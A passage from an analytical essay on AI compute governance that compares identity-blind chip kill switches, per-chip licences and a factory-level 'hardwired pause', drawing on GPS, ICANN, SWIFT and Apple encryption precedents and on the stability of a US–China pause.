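A system is neutral by policy if its operator could single somebody out but promises not to, and neutral by construction if the operator has no way to. An identity-blind gate would be neutral by construction, while most existing systems described as neutral are so only by policy.

Until 2000, the US military, which runs GPS, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, which could put a receiver's position off by up to 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that removed the error, so one group was exempt, but civilians everywhere got the same degraded signal.

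This caused trouble for Americans too. The US Coast Guard broadcast corrections for ships, which removed much of the error near the coast. During the 1991 Gulf War, the military turned the errors off because many of its own troops were using civilian receivers. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, citing the country's ability to deny the signal in a particular region. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature.

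The United States therefore gave up a restriction that affected all civilians once it had one it could target. Governments might likewise abandon a global AI switch if they had a targeted one that worked equally well. But a regional jammer can serve the same purpose as the old GPS errors, which was to deny an enemy accurate navigation. Stopping only an enemy's AI chips, by contrast, would not achieve what Buterin wants, because he worries about every military, including one's own. The United States also owned GPS and could change it without anyone's agreement.

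ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the internet's domain names. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russian domains such as .ru. ICANN refused within days, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no authority to impose sanctions. ICANN helps maintain the central list that tells computers where to find .ru, so it stayed neutral largely because of policy rather than technical limits. But Ukraine had no power to compel ICANN, so the refusal is weak evidence of how a signer would respond to an order from a government that could fine it or imprison its staff.

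SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions, also describes itself as neutral, but it did receive such orders. In March 2012 it disconnected about 30 Iranian banks because European Union law required it to. It reconnected most of them after the 2015 nuclear agreement, then suspended some again in 2018 under American pressure, although the EU was trying to save the agreement. In 2022 EU law required it to disconnect seven Russian banks in March and three more in June.

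SWIFT could obey an order to cut off particular banks because each message identifies the banks that send and receive it. The signers of a global message could not carry out a similar order, since nothing they could sign would stop only one country's chips. The strongest argument for building the gate so that it cannot single anyone out is that the signers would not need the courage to refuse such an order.

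The Russian case also shows why governments would want a switch that can target. In March 2022 the EU left Gazprombank connected to SWIFT so that its members could keep paying for Russian gas. With an all-or-nothing system, EU governments would have had to cut off every bank, including their own, or find another way to punish Russia.

### Keeping the design in later chips

A government that can't make the signers target a particular country or firm can still make manufacturers change the next chip. Something similar happened with encryption. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users after the British government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Apple had designed the system so that even Apple couldn't read the data, so the dispute was about whether it could keep offering that design.

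AI chips would be especially exposed to altered gates because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip has an altered gate, the altered chips would supply about 70% of covered computing power after one year and 91% after two. A government could therefore regain most of its ability to target within two years, even if nobody broke an original gate.

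The other signers could respond by refusing to sign until the manufacturer restored the old design. That would stop the world's chips over a dispute about one model, so the threat might not be convincing. Letting inspectors from several countries examine each new model before it could be sold would be more practical. The inspectors would also have to look for any licence check separate from the gate.

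### A pause built into the factories

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. Under such a pause, which might last ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models but can't efficiently perform some of the operations that training needs. Governments would register existing training-capable chips and verify that nobody was using them for training.

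Inference-only chips need no weekly message, so neither a hostile signer nor a lost key could stop them. The table compares this plan with the two kinds of switch.

| | Global signature | Licence for each chip | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal needed after sale | The same message for every chip | A separate licence for every chip | None |
| Effect on a stolen or smuggled chip | None outside a pause | The chip stops when its licence runs out | None for an inference-only chip |
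| What stops during a pause | All computing on covered chips | Computing on any chips the regulator chooses | Training of new frontier models |
| Main openings for targeting | Later chip designs, and controls outside the gate | Every decision on a licence | Approval of models, allocation of chips and access to research sites |

The plan acts on factories because there are few of them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that new AI chips would be much easier to track than those already sold. Fithian points out that one Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, and one German company makes their mirrors. He also argues that cheating would be hard to hide, since training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

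Inference-only chips are partly ready. *Hardwired*, an article on the start-up Taalas, describes a chip with Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model permanently encoded in its circuits. Taalas claims the chip runs the model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody has published an independent test. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inference-only chips are one to four years away. They warn that people could probably adapt some current inference chips for training without much effort, so future designs would have to be deliberately bad at training.

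### Who would approve the models and allocate the chips

Holliday suggests that the new chips could run only models approved as meeting safety standards. Such a chip could pass the identity-blind test, because it would accept or reject the same models wherever the chip was. But each model belongs to a particular developer, so the list of approved models could still shut out one country's companies. If the approving body accepted five American models and no Chinese ones, every new chip would follow that list, and China's AI companies could not run their own models on the new chips.

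Anyone can use a published authorization message, but running the model it approves also requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An approver could therefore favour an army by approving its private model, and no other chip owner could benefit even if the approval were public.

The plan could avoid this by leaving out the list of approved models. A chip that is bad at training would run anybody's existing model, including one that had failed its safety tests. If the weights were fixed in the circuits, approval would happen once, at the factory, and nobody could withdraw it from chips already sold. However, Taalas's chip has rewritable memory for small additions that adjust the model, so the rules would have to specify which additions were allowed.

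Holliday and Fithian acknowledge part of the problem in a Mint op-ed with the economist Barry Eichengreen. They warn that the developers of today's frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevented it. A ten-year pause would protect those companies from any competitor that had not yet trained a frontier model.

Allocation raises the same difficulty with physical chips. The op-ed proposes controls on training-capable chips, advanced lithography machines and rare earths. The governments that control these supplies could also withhold them from factories making permitted chips, or let those factories sell only to friendly countries. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so both sides could apply pressure. The pressure would work slowly because chips already in use would keep running.

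The paper also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Somebody would have to choose which researchers got in, and the host country could seize the preserve's chips if the agreement collapsed.

The existing stock of chips may be the hardest thing to negotiate. If production stopped and the United States and China kept their chips, the United States would keep its lead of about seven to one and could resume training with a large advantage if the pause failed. China might insist that both start with equal stocks. To come down to China's level, the United States would have to give up about 86% of its computing power.

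Whatever they agreed, the pause would last only as long as each country found it worthwhile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified US–China pause in which each side can gain by advancing in secret. Computing power keeps growing even if both sides comply, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible for 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start.

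Buterin's pause of one to two years would fit within 31.8 months, but a ten-year pause would not. The comparison is rough because the model assumes that chips keep running for purposes other than training, whereas Buterin's switch would stop them. The hardwired pause would slow the growth that makes cheating easier, since factories would no longer add training-capable chips. Better training methods would still reduce the number of chips a cheat needed, and under the op-ed's proposal the length of the pause depends partly on how quickly those methods improve.

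Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, though he adds that severe AI-enabled cyberattacks could change that quickly. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that American voters already want a pause on AI itself. Such support might persuade a government to pause AI, but it would not by itself give it a reason to prefer a switch that also stopped its own army's AI.
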